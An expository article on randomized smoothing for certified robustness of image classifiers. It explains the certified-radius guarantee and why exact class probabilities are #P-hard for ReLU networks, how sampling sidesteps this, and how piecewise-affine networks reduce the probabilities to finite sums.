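# Computing the class probabilities of a smoothed classifier: why exact evaluation is hard, when piecewise-affine models allow it, and how sampling replaces it

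## What is a smoothed classifier, and why do its probabilities matter?

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one class from a fixed set. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier return a wrong class. Neural networks that do very well on ordinary photographs usually misclassify photographs altered this way.

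Stronger attacks have broken most of the many defences that researchers have proposed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a certain ball around a given input changes the prediction, so the guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts randomized smoothing among the most promising protections, along with training on adversarial examples and formal verification, but notes that smoothing lowers accuracy. The main attraction of smoothing is that it scales to large problems. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

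### From a base classifier to a smoothed one

The version in general use comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function from inputs with d coordinates to classes. Take an input x and add noise ε ~ N(0, σ²I), meaning that every coordinate gets its own independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The number σ is the noise level, and it is the same for every input. The class probability of class c is then the chance that f returns c on the noisy input:

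p_c(x) = P(f(x + ε) = c).

The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest of these probabilities. For a photograph, this is like covering it with television static in every possible way, recording what f returns each time, and keeping the most frequent answer.

The exact methods all rest on a geometric view of these probabilities. The base classifier divides the input space into decision regions, one for each class. The noisy input x + ε follows a Gaussian distribution centred at x, so p_c(x) is the integral of the Gaussian density over the region of class c. This region can have a very complicated shape.

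A one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues' appendix shows that g and f can disagree. Let f return class −1 on the interval from about −0.61 to 0.61 and class 1 everywhere else, and let σ = 1. Then f(0) = −1, but a Gaussian centred at 0 has only about 46% of its mass on the interval, so g(0) = 1. A Gaussian centred anywhere else has even less mass there, so g returns 1 everywhere.

For images of realistic size, the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is a Euclidean distance of about 194 (σ√d) from the original, while the distances that smoothing can certify are closer to 1. A network trained only on clean images may do badly on such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise. *Laplace-Bridged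 Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the need for a noise-aware base model as one of the method's two limitations. A higher σ also destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

### The guarantee

Let c_A be the most likely class at x and p_A its probability, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a threshold, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns c_A at every point closer to x, in Euclidean distance, than

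R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This R is the certified radius. Often one has a figure for p_A only. All the other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so p_B can be no larger than that, and because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, then R = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. With the same σ, p_A = 0.9 would give a radius of 0.64, and p_A = 0.999 would give 1.55.

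The formula for R comes from finding how small c_A's share could become when a perturbation δ moves the Gaussian's centre from x to x + δ. We know only that the region where f returns c_A holds a share p_A of the Gaussian around x. In the worst case, this region consists of the points where the ratio of the new density to the old one is lowest. At a point z, the ratio is a constant times exp(δᵀz/σ²), so it increases in the direction of δ and does not vary at right angles to it. The worst region is therefore a half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.) For the half-space to hold mass p_A under the old Gaussian, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of c_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) at worst. By the same reasoning,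 the runner-up's share can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) at most. These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R. In the worked case, a perturbation of length 1 could lower p_A from 0.99 to about 0.63 at worst, and only a perturbation of length 1.16 or more could lower it to one half.

The result is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with those probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its answer. Two earlier papers proved smaller radii for the same construction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee, using inequalities from privacy theory. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) improved it with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two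 distributions are.

Tightness here refers to the worst base classifier, so a particular f may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. In the interval example above, g never changes, so its true radius is infinite, yet p_A at x = 0 is only 0.54 and the formula gives R = 0.1. (For a two-class linear f, the certified and true radii are equal.) The certificate can be this loose because the theorem has to hold for every f, whatever its architecture. The certificate depends only on the class probabilities, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the black-box property. Two networks with the same probabilities at x get the same radius, even if they have nothing else in common. This is why it matters to compute those probabilities well.

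### Safe bounds in place of exact values

The theorem still holds if p_A is replaced by a lower bound and p_B by an upper bound, provided the lower bound is at least as large as the upper one. Because R increases with p_A and decreases with p_B, these bounds can only shorten the radius. If the true p_A is 0.99 but one can prove only that it is at least 0.98, the radius in the worked case drops from 1.16 to 1.03 and is still valid. Overestimating p_A as 0.999 would give a radius of 1.55, and there may well be an adversarial perturbation within it. A certificate therefore needs bounds, which can be crude, rather than estimates that are accurate on average.

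Replacing p_B by 1 − p_A is one such cautious step. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare the two forms of the radius and point out that σΦ⁻¹(p_A) certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less, whereas the form with a separate p_B still can. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the form with a separate p_B gives R of about 0.18. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used the simpler form because they found that almost all the probability outside the top class usually goes to one runner-up, which makes 1 − p_A close to p_B.

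The figure for p_A must also be a share of all the noisy inputs. Some systems discard noisy inputs on which the model is unsure and count only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine out of ten. If one class gets nine tenths of the kept inputs, the region where the system both keeps the input and returns that class may hold only 0.09 of the Gaussian. The proof above controls the mass of a fixed region, so it doesn't apply to a ratio whose denominator changes as the centre moves. In a one-dimensional counterexample from Khilji and colleagues, with σ = 1, the leading class has 57.6% of the kept draws and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. They also prove that using the share of kept inputs as p_A is sound when the set of inputs the filter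 keeps is convex.

### Predicting is easier than certifying

Evaluating g(x) and finding the certified radius involve the same integrals, but evaluating g(x) requires only knowing which class has the largest probability. If p_A is 0.9, an estimate that is off by 0.3 still identifies the right class. The task is hard only when the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities.

The radius depends on the exact value of p_A and becomes more sensitive to it as p_A approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, lowering p_A from 0.505 to 0.5 shortens the radius by about 0.006, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.985 shortens the radius by about 0.08, roughly twelve times as much. Certifying a large radius therefore requires knowing precisely how rarely f errs under noise, which makes certifying much slower than predicting. With the sampling algorithms of Cohen and colleagues, a prediction on ImageNet from 100 noisy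 copies took 0.15 seconds, and a certificate from about 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

### Hard and soft smoothing

Most neural networks produce a score for each class, between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Hard smoothing averages the answers over the noise, so each noisy input counts fully for one class, and the averages are the probabilities p_c defined above. Soft smoothing averages the scores instead. Li and colleagues used hard smoothing, as did Cohen and colleagues, while Lecuyer and colleagues used soft smoothing.

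Hard and soft smoothing can return different classes. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a score of 0.51 on 60% of noisy inputs and 0.01 on the other 40%. Hard smoothing returns A with p_A = 0.6, but soft smoothing returns the other class because A's average score is only 0.31. The radii can differ even when the classes agree. If the network gave A a score of 0.6 on every input, hard smoothing would make p_A equal to 1 and the radius infinite, while soft smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of about 0.13.

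The same formula works for both. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that if you average any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise and apply Φ⁻¹, the result changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. The function can be a network's score for class c, or one that is 1 where f returns class c and 0 elsewhere. The two largest average scores can therefore replace p_A and p_B, but the certificate then covers the soft smoothed classifier, not the hard one. Networks usually compute their scores with the softmax function, which has an adjustable "temperature". As *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, lowering the temperature towards zero pushes the scores towards 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest, so in the limit soft smoothing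 becomes hard smoothing.

### Where the randomness is

For a fixed base classifier and noise level, p_c(x) is a fixed number, so g returns the same class for x every time. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that g is a deterministic classifier, despite the word "randomized" in the method's name. Randomness enters when a program estimates the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies of x. The program only approximates g, and it may return different classes on different runs when x is near a boundary of g, where two classes have almost equal probabilities. Maho and colleagues stress that the certificate applies to the ideal g.

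A program that evaluated the integrals exactly would compute g itself, and its certificate would hold with certainty. Cohen and colleagues stated that exact evaluation is impossible when f is a neural network. A few months later, Salman and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it is "not clear how to compute" p_A and p_B exactly in that case.

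## Why can the probabilities not be computed exactly for a deep network?

Papers on randomized smoothing tend to deal with exact evaluation in a single sentence. Cohen and colleagues did not prove that it is impossible. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) wrote in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that a smoothed network "cannot be evaluated exactly, due to the expectation" (the average over the noise). The expectation can't be the whole reason, because some averages over Gaussian noise are easy to compute. For example, if f is a two-class linear classifier and x lies at distance m from the boundary, on the side of class A, then p_A = Φ(m/σ).

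Behind words like "impossible" and "intractable" there are three separate claims:

- **Queries.** A program that can only run f and see its answers can never pin down p_c with finitely many runs. A program that reads the network's weights escapes this limit.
- **Known methods.** Nobody has a usable formula for the integral when f is a deep network, and integrating on a grid takes far too many points. A better method could change this.
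- **Complexity.** Even with every weight known, finding p_c exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This covers all algorithms, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Queries alone never settle the value

Suppose a deterministic program evaluates f at N points and gets class A every time. f could return A everywhere, in which case p_A = 1. It could also return A only inside tiny balls around the N queried points and class B everywhere else, in which case p_A can be made as close to 0 as we like by shrinking the balls. The program gets the same answers in both cases, so it must output the same number, and in one of them that number is wrong by almost one half or more. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the same answers lead to the same next query.

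Queries cannot determine the probabilities exactly even if f is known to be very simple. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and f returns A above some unknown threshold and B below it. Any finite number of queries shows only that the threshold lies between two neighbouring query points. This determines p_A only up to the Gaussian mass between those points, which shrinks with further queries but never reaches zero.

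Random queries help because placing the balls in the example requires knowing where the program will query f. If f is already fixed when the program draws its points from the Gaussian, nearly all of them land outside the balls, where f returns B. The sample may still be unrepresentative by chance, so sampling gives a bound that is very probably correct.

The argument applies fully to a model behind a web service that returns only class names. But the person who trained the model also has its weights, and can use them to reason about infinitely many inputs at once, as in the formula for the linear classifier.

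### Formulas and grids

When an integral has no closed form, the usual numerical method is to place k nodes along each axis, evaluate the function at every combination of nodes, and take a weighted sum of the results. This works very well in one dimension, but it takes k^d evaluations in d dimensions.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 coordinates. With only two nodes per axis, the grid has 2^3072 points, or about 6 × 10^924, which is far too many to evaluate. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of grid points has more than 45,000 digits. A grid with two nodes per axis would also be very coarse. The standard two-node rule for a Gaussian puts them at −σ and +σ from the centre, so the program would evaluate f only at the corners of one cube. Sparse grids leave out most of the combinations,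 but their accuracy depends on the function being smooth, and f jumps from one class to another.

These numbers rule out grids, but another method might still compute the integral easily. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 would need the same 2^3072 grid points, yet the classifier's p_A is a single value of Φ. A different argument is needed to show that no formula or algorithm could compute p_A as easily for deep networks.

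### The proof that exact evaluation is #P-hard

The argument turns a counting problem that computer scientists believe to be very hard into a question about p_A. The counting problem starts with a logical formula that has n variables, each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and the formula joins clauses with "and". An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. The problem is to count how many of the 2^n assignments satisfy the formula.

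#P is the class of all such counting problems, in which a computer can quickly check whether a given candidate is a solution. ("Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Leslie Valiant introduced the class in 1979. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete: it belongs to #P, and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in #P.

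Now take any formula and build a function of n real numbers z_1, …, z_n. A positive z_i stands for "variable i is true" and a negative one for "variable i is false". The literal "variable i" becomes z_i, and "not variable i" becomes −z_i. Then let

F(z) = min over clauses of (max over the clause's literals of ±z_i).

The maximum for a clause is positive exactly when at least one of its literals is true, and the minimum over clauses is positive exactly when every clause has a true literal. So F(z) > 0 exactly when the signs of z satisfy the formula.

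F is also a neural network of the most common kind. A ReLU unit computes ReLU(t) = max(0, t), and two identities build maxima and minima from it:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

To compute the maximum of more than two values, the network takes maxima in pairs and repeats this on the results until one value remains. It can carry a value a through a layer unchanged as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). The whole network needs polynomially many units, and a program can construct it quickly from the formula.

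Let f return class A where F(z) > 0 and class B elsewhere, and smooth f at x = 0. The noisy input is then just the noise. Each coordinate is positive or negative with probability one half, independently of the others and whatever the value of σ, so the signs behave like n fair coins. Every pattern of signs has probability 1/2^n, and therefore

p_A = (number of satisfying assignments)/2^n.

Multiplying p_A by 2^n gives the number of solutions, so computing p_A is #P-hard. The same construction works at any point x other than 0 if the first layer subtracts x from the input.

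Take (z_1 or z_2) and (z_2 or z_3). If z_2 is positive, both clauses hold whatever the other signs are, which gives four of the eight patterns. If z_2 is negative, z_1 and z_3 must both be positive, which gives one more. So p_A = 5/8 = 0.625. Written with ReLU units, the network is

F(z) = z_2 + u − ReLU(u − v), where u = ReLU(z_1 − z_2) and v = ReLU(z_3 − z_2).

For the noise (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), u is 1.5 and v is 2.0, so F = 0.3 and f returns A. If the third coordinate is −0.5 instead, v drops to 0.7, F becomes −0.5 and f returns B. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.625 certifies a radius of about 0.16 around the origin.

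For these networks, the two-node grid is exact because F's sign depends only on the signs of the coordinates. It takes eight evaluations in the example and 2^n in general. The probability of each piece of the region is easy to find, and the only hard part is finding how many pieces belong to class A.

For most networks, p_A is a number like Φ(0.3), whose digits never end, so no program could print it in full. In the construction, however, p_A is a fraction with at most n binary digits, so any approximation with an error below half of 2^−n identifies it. The hardness result therefore also applies to computing p_A to about n correct binary digits.

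### Whether a class can occur, and whether it wins

Even deciding whether p_A > 0 is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a yes, such as a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is a standard NP-hard problem. In the construction above, p_A > 0 exactly when the formula has at least one solution, so deciding whether p_A > 0 is at least as hard.

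With two classes, the smoothed classifier g returns A when p_A > 1/2. Deciding whether p_A exceeds 1/2 belongs with the class PP (probabilistic polynomial time). A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some fast program that flips coins answers yes with probability above one half exactly when the correct answer is yes. The margin above one half may be as small as 2^−n, which is too small to detect with any reasonable number of repetitions. The standard complete problem for PP is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a Boolean circuit (a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates) output true.

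To transfer this to formulas in clauses, start from a circuit with n variables and m gates. The Tseitin encoding, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use for a related purpose, adds a variable for the output of each gate and short clauses that force it to the correct value. Each assignment of the original variables fixes all the new ones, so the number of solutions stays the same. But there are now n + m variables, and "more than half" means something else. One extra variable t repairs this:

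- If t is true, require the encoded clauses. This gives as many solutions as the circuit has.
- If t is false, require only a single clause with m + 1 literals. It rules out exactly 2^(n−1) of the 2^(n+m) assignments.

The new formula has 2^(n+m) − 2^(n−1) more solutions than the circuit. With t included, half of all assignments is 2^(n+m), so more than half satisfy the new formula exactly when the circuit has more than 2^(n−1) solutions, which is more than half of its own assignments. Adding "not t" to each encoded clause and "t" to the long one puts the formula in the required form. Predicting g's class is therefore PP-hard in the worst case.

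The proof uses one clause whose length grows with the circuit. It needs a clause of this kind because, when every clause has at most a fixed number of literals, an algorithm that Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams published in 2021 decides in polynomial time whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Counting the satisfying assignments exactly is still #P-hard under that limit.

### Published results for ReLU networks

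The closest published result is in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), which proves that counting the inputs in a given region for which a network's output violates a safety requirement is #P-complete. Inputs are rounded to a finite number of decimals so that the count is finite. The counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so the proof also has to relate the number of unsafe inputs to the number of satisfying assignments of a formula. It does this with a 2017 proof by Katz and others that checking a safety requirement is NP-complete, in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. The share of unsafe inputs is a class probability with uniform noise on a box in place of Gaussian noise. In the paper's running example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, has 8,951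 unsafe inputs out of 10,201, or 87.7%.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, study the more general task of proving statements about the probabilities of a network's outputs when its inputs follow a given distribution. Because the case of uniformly distributed inputs includes the problem of Marzari and colleagues, they conclude that the general task is #P-hard. They note that this does not determine which instances can be solved in practice, and their experiments support this. On a robustness benchmark that uses ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, their program took 21 seconds on average to compute bounds that hold with certainty, while an earlier program took 33 minutes.

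These problems are hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network with a single output is positive anywhere. If the network is positive at one point, it is positive on a small ball around that point, and every ball has positive Gaussian probability. Deciding whether p_A > 0 is therefore the same problem when class A means a positive output.

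Froese and colleagues start their proof from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. For each edge between nodes i and j, the network contains the term |x_i − x_j|, made from two ReLU units and multiplied by the edge's weight. Setting x_i to 1 for a group of nodes and to 0 for the rest makes the output equal to the total weight of the edges that leave the group. They show that the output is positive somewhere only if some group has a positive total, and deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete. The network has no constant terms, so halving the input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, so restricting the inputs to a small box does not make the problem easier. Checking that the output stays below a threshold is hard on every set of inputs that contains a ball, however small.

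*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, for one problem, the difficulty does not depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights that a little noise would destroy. The problem is to decide whether the network's output stays below a threshold for every input in a box. Each weight lies between −1 and 1 and receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, about 0.0005. The theorem does not directly apply to class probabilities, because it concerns this threshold problem and adds noise to the weights, not the inputs.

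Soltanalian encodes a formula with m clauses in a network with one hidden layer, using four ReLU units per clause and one spare unit. Distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses is NP-hard. The network's maximum output is at least m/60 above the threshold for one kind of formula and at least m/60 below it for the other. The noise shifts the output by an amount that also grows in proportion to m but is smaller than this margin, so it changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, and few researchers believe such algorithms exist.

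### How slow does exact counting have to be?

Calling a problem #P-hard compares it with other problems and does not put a running time on it. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Until recently, many lower bounds rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that even deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause has a solution takes 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Brunner and colleagues report, for clauses of any fixed length these algorithms count the solutions in

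2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps.

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. For networks built from such formulas as above, the same algorithms give p_A exactly.

The two-clause example, which also appears in Dias and Lima (2026), *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, shows how one version of the method works. This version writes true as 1 and false as 0, gives each clause a score of 1 if it holds and 0 if not, and multiplies the scores. Adding these products over all assignments gives the number of solutions. The two clauses share z_2, so one can't count their solutions separately. Replacing z_2 in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)z_2 + Tz_3 changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause no longer contains z_2, so the problem splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope of −2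 give the total at T = 0, which is 5. In general the total is a polynomial in T. The algorithm computes the total and its rates of change at values of T where the problem nearly splits, then uses them to recover the total at T = 0.

This has no practical consequences for smoothing. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that both refutations come with a plain statement that the algorithms are not meant to be run. Dias and Lima calculated where OpenAI's general bound drops below 2^n, which depends on a constant the bound leaves unspecified. The crossover is at about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, and about 10^126 if it is 3. They also traced the constants through the proof of the sharper bound, which covers formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. That bound guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when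 the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture from 1990, has not been refuted. It implies that no algorithm decides satisfiability in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold under it with a very slightly smaller exponent, and they state a matching hypothesis for counting. All these results are conditional, because nobody has proved that problems in #P take more than polynomial time on an ordinary computer. The nearest unconditional result concerns circuits that can only add and multiply. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports on an AI proof that no such circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that Valiant used in 1979 as a leading example of a hard counting problem.

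### Why sampling works anyway

Sampling gives useful values of p_A for networks with millions of weights, which may seem to contradict all this. The explanation is that the hardness results and the sampling methods concern different kinds of accuracy. Suppose the true p_c is 0.001:

| Accuracy required | Acceptable answers | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.001 only | #P-hard |
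| Additive error of 0.01 | 0 to 0.011 | Easy with random draws |
| Relative error of 10% | 0.0009 to 0.0011 | NP-hard if p_c may be arbitrarily small |

Sampling can estimate p_c to within a small additive error by drawing noisy copies of x and taking the share that f assigns to class c. With about 38,000 draws, this share is within 0.01 of p_c with 99.9% confidence. The number of draws is the same whether the input has three coordinates or 150,528, and it does not depend on the shape of the decision regions. A larger network only makes each draw slower. A small additive error is therefore easy to achieve even for the networks in the hardness proof. For a formula with 100 variables, sampling can quickly tell whether the share of satisfying assignments is near 0.6 or near 0.1.

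Sampling cannot distinguish such a formula with no solution from one with exactly one. The probability p_A is 0 in the first case and 2^−100 in the second, so one would need about 10^30 draws to expect to see class A once. An algorithm that guarantees a relative error of, say, 10% would have to return exactly 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second. It would therefore decide satisfiability, so guaranteeing a relative error is NP-hard. For a class that appears in at least a few per cent of draws, sampling can achieve a small relative error, because a small additive error is then also a small relative one.

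For rarer events, Marzari and colleagues combine random choices with exact counting. Their program repeatedly cuts the input region in two and keeps one half at random. It places each cut at the median of some sampled unsafe inputs so that the halves contain similar numbers of unsafe inputs. Once the region is small enough, the program counts the unsafe inputs exactly, scales the result back up, and adds a safety factor. The smallest result over several repetitions is, with high probability, a lower bound on the share of unsafe inputs. The program still calls an exact verifier at every stage, so it is slow on networks where yes-or-no verification is slow.

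The cases that make exact computation hard matter least for smoothing. The PP-hard cases of prediction are those in which p_A differs from one half by something like 2^−n. The certified radius is then practically zero, so knowing g's class would guarantee almost nothing. Computing the radius can also be hard when p_B is at or near 1. In the earlier formula with 100 variables, the radius of class B around the origin is infinite if the formula has no solution, because p_B = 1. If the formula has exactly one solution, p_B = 1 − 2^−100 and the radius is about 11.5σ. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard in general, but a certificate of 3σ is valid in both, and sampling can provide it. Sampling needs a very large number of samples to rule out rare errors only when the radius to be certified is very large.

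### Can one get the same accuracy without random draws?

A computer makes each Gaussian number from a finite string of random bits. The calculation from bits to noise to the network's answer is therefore a Boolean circuit, and p_c is, up to rounding, the share of bit strings on which it outputs "class c". Estimating this share within a fixed additive error is called the circuit acceptance probability problem. The problem is easy for an algorithm that can use random bits, but nobody knows a deterministic algorithm that solves it in polynomial time for all circuits.

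Most complexity theorists nevertheless expect that one exists. The usual evidence is a group of theorems showing that, if certain problems are hard enough, we can use them to generate a short list of pseudorandom bit strings, which no small circuit can distinguish from random ones. Averaging over the list then gives the estimate. A 2023 theorem by Chen, Rothblum, Tell and Yogev, which Brunner and colleagues mention, derives a result of this type from the assumption that deciding the truth of logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" takes nearly exponential time, even for randomized algorithms.

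Such a list of test points is compatible with the earlier argument about queries. The classifier with tiny balls around N queried points needs at least some units for every ball, so it grows with the number of queries. This counterexample is ruled out if the program knows in advance that the network is smaller than that and the inputs have finite precision. For formulas in clauses, part of this is already proved without any assumption. A generator that Noam Nisan published in 1991 gives deterministic additive estimates in slightly more than polynomial time, even for the formulas that make exact evaluation #P-hard.

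Ordinary smoothing programs are deterministic in a weaker sense, because they take their noise from a seeded pseudorandom generator. Their confidence level is calculated as if the draws were truly random, and nobody has proved that the generators in common software libraries are good enough for every network.

### Hard formulas and trained networks

All the hardness results in this section are about the worst case. They show that no algorithm is fast on every network unless some widely believed conjecture is false, and their proofs use networks built to encode a formula or a graph. A network trained on photographs may have decision regions that are much easier to compute with. Formulas, too, are often easier than the worst case, and satisfiability solvers routinely handle industrial ones with many thousands of variables. Soltanalian explicitly says that the theorem on noisy weights does not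 show that typical trained networks are hard.

There is no proof that they are easy, either. Computing p_c exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether class c has any probability at all, and experience with that simpler yes-or-no problem is mixed. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact verifiers had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (outputs of individual units), and had reached that size only with networks trained to be easier to verify, which somewhat limited what the networks could express.

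The difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. In the hardness proof, n is both the number of variables and the number of input coordinates, so the proof does not cover networks with a small, fixed number of inputs. The single-layer problem of Froese and colleagues, with m hidden units and d inputs, requires checking only about 2m^(d−1) directions. With 100 units and three inputs, a laptop can check the roughly 20,000 directions in well under a second. With 100 units and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about 2 × 10^6142, which is too large to be useful.

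## How does a piecewise-affine classifier turn the integral into a finite sum?

A two-class linear classifier has one flat boundary, so its class probability is a single value of Φ. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and applies a different affine map on each. Every piece has flat sides, and so does the part of it where a given class has the highest score. The class probability is therefore a finite sum of Gaussian integrals over flat-sided sets. This is consistent with the #P-hardness proof because the sum can have too many terms to compute.

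### Linear regions

An affine function is a linear map plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, define a function as piecewise affine if finitely many polytopes cover the input space and the function is affine on each of them. A polytope here means the set of points u that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, such as u_1 + u_2 ≥ 1. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary. Some of the polytopes must extend to infinity, since together they cover the whole space. (Stricter authors reserve the word for bounded sets and call the unbounded ones polyhedra.)

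The graph of a continuous piecewise-affine function of one variable is a chain of straight segments. For example, the absolute value |t| is piecewise affine with two pieces, but the square t² is not piecewise affine because its graph is curved everywhere.

A ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive, in which case the unit is on, and by 0 otherwise, in which case it is off. If we fix which units are on, the whole network becomes a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. The list of which units are on and off is the activation pattern, and all network inputs with the same pattern form a linear region.

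*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network. For example, they differ on whether two neighbouring pieces with the same affine function count as one. For class probabilities, the simplest choice is one region per activation pattern. Every input has exactly one pattern, so these regions fill the space without overlapping. If two neighbouring regions share an affine function, treating them separately adds a term to the sum but doesn't change its value.

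### Which networks are piecewise affine?

A chain of piecewise-affine layers is piecewise affine, so one can check that a network is piecewise affine by checking each layer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) does this for the usual layers of image classifiers, and the first five rows of the table follow its account.

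| Component | What it computes | Effect on the linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, convolution, average pooling | Fixed weighted sums | None |
| Residual connection | Adds an earlier layer's output to a later one | None |
| Batch normalisation at inference | Fixed shift and scaling | None |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | One slope for positive inputs, another for negative ones | One inequality per unit |
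| Max pooling | Largest value in a group | One inequality for each other member of the group |
| GELU, SiLU | Smooth curve | Network leaves the class |
| Softmax attention | Products and exponentials of the input | Network leaves the class |
| Layer normalisation | Division by the spread of the current activations | Network leaves the class |

Batch normalisation and layer normalisation both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes these from the current batch of images during training but uses stored values at inference, so at inference it is a fixed affine map. Layer normalisation always computes them from the activations of the input it is processing. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the denominator then depends on the input, which makes the layer nonlinear.

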